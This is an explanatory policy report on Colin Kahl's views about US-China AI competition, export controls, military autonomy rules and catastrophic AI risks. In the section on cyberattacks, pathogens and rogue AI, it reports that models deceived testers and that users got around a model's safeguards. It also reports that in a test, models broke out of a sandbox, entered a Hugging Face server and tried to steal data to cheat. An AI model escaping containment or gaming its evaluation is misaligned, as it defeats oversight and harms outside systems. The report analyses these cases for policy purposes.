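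If the first country to build self-improving AI gains a lasting advantage, Washington should put chips and laboratory security ahead of almost everything else. If not, it should spend much more of the money on factories and foreign customers. Strict chip controls make sense in both cases, which may be why Kahl has not had to choose between the two views.

A Brookings commentary on the H200 decision argues that AI progress had reached a plateau and that critics of the sales rely on the belief that superintelligence is near. But progress continued, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Kahl used that case to argue that even a six-month lead is valuable because it gives banks and power companies time to repair such flaws. His *Foreign Affairs* argument also does not depend on superintelligence, since it is about Chinese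 companies using American chips to spread cheaper AI abroad and put it into machines.

### Objections to the controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that Huawei is close behind and that American restrictions could cause the United States to lose the race. Kahl acknowledged that Huang had information he lacked, but based on the public evidence he thought it "ridiculous to assert that Huawei is nipping at NVIDIA's heels." The production figures support Kahl's view. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, but the lost sales are still real. The Brookings commentary warns that strict controls may be ineffective while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

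Others think the controls defeat their own purpose. CSIS finds that they led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency in chips, and that Washington has used them to raise revenue and as leverage in trade talks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly expects denying China American chips to speed up its search for domestic ones and reduce its reliance on American technology. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute defends the H200 decision on other grounds, arguing in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that data centers, electricity and speed of construction now matter more than access to any one chip.

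In his lecture, Kahl accepted that the controls had probably made China slightly more determined to become self-sufficient, but said it had already been highly motivated. He thought the controls were a bad policy but that removing them would be worse, and told his audience to allow for his bias as a former Biden official.

The critics are right that controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. But Huawei already had more demand than it could meet in 2026. It needs better machines and memory, and it can't get them quickly, however determined it is. Hsu's argument also supports Kahl in one respect. China can build power plants and data centers very fast, so if those now decide the competition, a chip shortage is one of the few things slowing it down.

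Kahl still expects China to eventually make good enough chips in large numbers. In the interview, he said only that the controls gave the United States time. On this view, the controls are worthwhile only if Washington uses the delay well, for example on the factories and foreign investments he has called for.

### Remote access and Moonshot

The Trump administration issued a rule restricting rented compute in November 2026. The rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

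Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure based on a chip's calculations per second and their precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, a small number for training a frontier model. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

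The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but mostly exempts buyers with American headquarters. This could work against another of Kahl's aims. He had named Brazil and Indonesia among the countries most likely to attract American AI investment, and their governments may not like a rule that makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to build data centers.

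Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents compute abroad to train its models. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay its next major model, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. Its competitor Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source expected the new rule to delay that model further, to early 2027 or later.

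This is what Kahl's argument predicts, but the evidence is early and partial. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff, which has not happened. Z.AI was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distill. The companies added those safeguards themselves, so the delay supports Kahl's view that distillation helped China keep up but does not show that export controls work.

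Both companies are also adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, Constantin reported. Z.AI has partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips. It also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large. Kahl's case will be much stronger if Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 are released late and are well behind the American models of 2027. If they are close to the frontier after training on Huawei chips, his critics will have been right about how quickly China could replace American chips.

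## Military AI, catastrophic risks and talks with China, 2025 to 2026

Kahl wants the United States to keep its lead in AI partly for military reasons. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, he used the "OODA loop" to explain what AI does for armed forces. This is the Pentagon's name for a cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. The force that completes the cycle faster can strike before its enemy understands what is happening.

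### AI from sensor to strike

AI can help at every step. Drones and satellites use software that recognizes objects in images to help commanders observe. Kahl thinks AI matters most when commanders orient themselves, which means making sense of what the sensors have collected, because the military gathers far more data than people can read. His example is Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources into one live picture of both sides' forces. The US military has used it against the Islamic State, to help Ukraine, and in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

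AI can also recommend decisions, such as which targets to hit, with which weapons, and how to supply the units involved. In 2025 Kahl said he could imagine an AI adviser that works alongside a commander's intelligence officer and lawyer and tests whole plans in simulation, but that the military was nowhere close to having one. Some weapons already act partly on their own. Ukrainian pilots steer drones using video goggles until jamming cuts the connection, and then software on the drone guides it to the target. Kahl expects the pressure of war to push armies toward drones that choose their own targets within limits a person sets.

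In his Stanford lecture, Kahl said China has the advantage in some parts of military AI. Its leaders decided in 2018 to adopt AI throughout their defense establishment, and its companies dominate the market for commercial drones and their parts. The United States has better intelligence and far more combat experience, because China has not fought a war since the 1970s.

Kahl wants the Pentagon to field thousands of cheap, partly autonomous drones so that China could not land troops on Taiwan and would therefore not try. He argues that drones and AI decision tools have mostly helped the defender in Ukraine, though he admitted that others could argue the opposite about AI's effect on the risk of war. He also acknowledged in the lecture that American companies have struggled to make cheap drones without Chinese parts, which leaves his plan to deter China dependent on an industry that China leads.

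### What the autonomous weapons directive requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy that Kahl's office drafted, took effect on January 25, 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

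The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) permits such weapons on certain conditions. Their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

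Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy, a position Kahl once held, is among them both times. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected do not need this review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people.

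The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels" of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying this ambiguity over from the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Kahl described the directive as stricter than it is. He told Chivvis that it requires "meaningful" human oversight and judgment "at all times." In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official similarly cited the directive for the view that a human operator has always been "in the loop." The directive contains no such rule, and a commander can use an approved autonomous weapon that picks its target after launch, provided the human judgment at earlier stages counts as appropriate.

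The directive also excludes autonomous cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon. Maven is probably excluded because it recommends targets but does not fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "kill chain," the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the rules closer to Kahl's account of AI in war, in which much of AI's influence comes before anyone fires.

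### Can a commander trust the weapon?

Chivvis thought most people would want a human to decide whether to kill, and asked why the world's strongest military could not insist on it. Kahl answered that people should always decide whether to use force, be confident that the result will be legal and match their aims, and be accountable for it. In his view, none of this requires someone to steer the weapon all the way to its target, and jamming can make that impossible.

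Kahl gave the example of an American anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar. Normally the pilot detects a radar, locks the missile onto it and fires. In another mode, the pilot fires before any radar is on, and the missile waits in the air while a decoy prompts the enemy to switch one on. The missile then attacks that radar, although nobody chose that particular one. Kahl accepts this because the missile's sensor is reliable, and he regards a drone's computer vision as another sensor. He said a drone is "just a weapon" if commanders have good reason to trust it to act legally and as they intend.

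Chivvis objected that the existence of such missiles did not make it a good idea to have more of them, and Kahl agreed that precedent alone proved nothing. The example does show that humans can control a weapon without constantly piloting it. It is much less useful for judging drones, because a radar gives off a distinctive signal, while a drone using a camera may have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

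It is unclear how the directive would classify the waiting missile. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The pilot chose a type of target, enemy radars, and the missile selected which radar to hit.

If trust is the standard, testing matters a great deal. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed funding of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Yet a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10 would give that office more to check. The bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them and to record how they selected targets, and it would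 create a database of failures and near misses. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate rules' prospects uncertain.

In a June 5 memorandum, President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review the policy every year. Meanwhile, the military's use of autonomous weapons is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December, the Pentagon had set internal deadlines for the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

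### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026, based on the principle that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. Kahl had welcomed faster adoption two months earlier, but he called speed "especially reckless" without legal and ethical limits. He also complained that the administration was removing the military lawyers and inspectors who understood those limits.

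Hegseth also required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had worked with the department since 2024 under a contract with restrictions against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In his lecture, Kahl said the Biden administration had agreed to these restrictions and the Trump administration had renewed them in 2025. When Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, the Pentagon took coercive actions against it in February and March, which Liang calls unprecedented.

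Kahl thought the Pentagon and Anthropic were each entitled to walk away if they disliked the other's terms. But he thought the government went "a bridge too far" when it threatened Anthropic's commercial relationships with companies such as Amazon and Google. He also found it ironic that an order to speed up had caused a crisis with the company whose models the military had integrated most deeply, including into Maven during the war with Iran.

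According to Kahl, Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle but thought its models were not ready for them. Kahl applies the same standard to the missile, so his sympathy for the company is consistent. His view that both sides could simply leave is less convincing, because a military that depends on a model in wartime cannot replace it immediately.

The June memorandum addressed this dependence. Contracts must now bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These measures protect the military from losing a system during an operation, but they also make it harder for companies to enforce limits on how the military uses their models.

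### Cyberattacks, pathogens and rogue AI

In November 2025, Kahl put a catastrophic cyberattack first among the dangers that worried him most. AI coding tools could make skilled hackers faster and let unskilled people write harmful programs. He imagined an attack that shut down hospitals, the East Coast's power grid or the stock market.

Kahl next discussed the risk that a model might help terrorists design a pathogen that is deadlier than COVID, spreads more easily and stays hidden longer. He acknowledged that terrorists have historically shown little interest in such attacks and that someone would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory. But laboratories are becoming more automated, and people can increasingly use them over the internet.

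His third concern was rogue AI, meaning powerful models that pursue their own goals against human wishes. Models had already deceived their testers, but Kahl thought they were not yet effective enough as *agents* (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to do great harm. He thought rogue AI could become a serious concern within five years.

The cyber danger became urgent within months. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anthropic at first gave only a few dozen companies access to Mythos. Kahl called Mythos a "skeleton key" to the internet and asked his Stanford audience to imagine that China had built one eight months before the United States. In 2025, he had said that China had already planted malware in American infrastructure, probably so that it could "turn off the lights" in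 a war.

This is a strong argument for a lead of even a few months, but a lead only postpones the danger. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made this point to Kahl in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an August 2026 podcast from the Freeman Spogli Institute. Even if Chinese models stay six to nine months behind, they will eventually become capable enough to be dangerous. Many of them are also *open-weight*, which means anyone can download them and remove their safeguards much more easily. The lead's value therefore depends on how many flaws companies repair before such models arrive.

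The Trump administration blocked Fable, a later version of Mythos, after users found ways around its safeguards. Kahl took this as a sign that officials now considered the danger real. He expected a similar moment for biology within about a year, because every frontier company he had spoken to had raised the possibility.

Agents also improved faster than his five-year estimate suggested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a closed environment. The models broke out onto the internet, got into a server at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and tried to steal information that would let them cheat on the test. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Kahl this was *reward hacking*, in which a model pursues a high score instead of doing what its developers intended.

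The incident does not quite match the rogue AI that Kahl described in 2025, because the models were trying to complete an assigned task. By August, he was saying that people should also worry about very capable agents that cause harm while following instructions, without evil intent. Both of his guests were friends and former colleagues, and their companies have an interest in how the public judges such incidents, although OpenAI had little to gain by inventing this one.

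### A narrow agreement with China

Kahl fears that a race to the bottom would make these dangers more likely. In July 2025, he and Mitre proposed narrow cooperation with China, which could start with sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practices.

Kahl draws his precedents from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox and supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that Beijing has similar reasons to cooperate on AI. It does not want terrorists to attack its networks or release a pathogen, and a Communist Party "obsessed with control" does not want AI that nobody controls.

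Neither precedent required the superpowers to give up much. Smallpox threatened both, and the treaty mainly restrained other countries while the superpowers kept their own arsenals. Both precedents are good models for keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists, but they offer little guidance for an agreement to slow AI development. Kahl doubts that such an agreement is possible, partly because neither side could verify it. AI will be part of almost everything, so inspectors could not count it as they can count bombers on a runway.

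One possible topic for talks, suggested by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is limiting which open-weight models companies release. Both governments might want such limits if the models could help terrorists. Kahl asked Chhabra whether Beijing would eventually impose a cap. Chhabra found it hard to imagine that it would not, given the party's need for control, but he also expected China to keep using cheap models to gain market share.

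The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Kahl had the impression that Beijing treated dialogue as a favor and set conditions that Washington would never accept, such as lifting export controls or promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Kahl himself wants to keep the export controls, which makes progress harder.

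In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, although Kahl placed the meeting at the G20. He also said China had taken years to agree, while CNAS (2026) describes a year of difficult diplomacy. The agreement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could still act on a false warning that AI had produced. Similarly, the Senate's defense bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets.

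### How Kahl's expectations fared in 2026

In November 2025, Kahl had seen "zero appetite" for such talks in the Trump administration, which was a fair description at the time. China had raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS.

The situation changed within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that American researchers and policy specialists traveled to China in April to discuss loss of control over AI, and found a basis for structured talks. AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Hegseth said afterward that the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*).

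Kahl had put the chance of a slowdown under Trump at zero. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon echoed him, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training during the year. Kahl had expected competition to make such restraint very hard for companies, so the pauses are evidence against his view, although short pauses at one company are far from a general slowdown.

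He was also too pessimistic about government oversight. He had correctly seen that some officials took cyber and biological risks seriously, but he expected no large regulatory framework under Trump. By August 2026, the administration had held back Mythos and Fable and apparently asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. These measures delayed releases but did not limit how fast companies could develop models. Kahl cited policy analyst Dean Ball's view that they were becoming a de facto licensing system. Kahl wanted clear standards and a predictable schedule, so that companies would know what the government would test and how long it would take.

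Kahl had thought that an incident was the most likely reason for anyone to "tap the brakes," and he had in mind a disaster such as a cyberattack that killed hospital patients. He was partly right. Mythos changed American policy, but it did so by showing what a model could do before anyone had used it to cause a catastrophe. After agents hacked outside systems, some people proposed that companies be able to shut down AI services on government orders. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) rejects this as a solution.

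Talks with China also went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in a September dialogue. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to use it to discuss slowing AI development, which is more than Kahl had thought feasible. Axios reported that after Trump and Xi met that month, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

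The incident channel closely resembles what Kahl and Mitre proposed fourteen months earlier. It may be hard to run. Before the September talks, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that no single American agency was clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about their risks, and that China had a similar problem.
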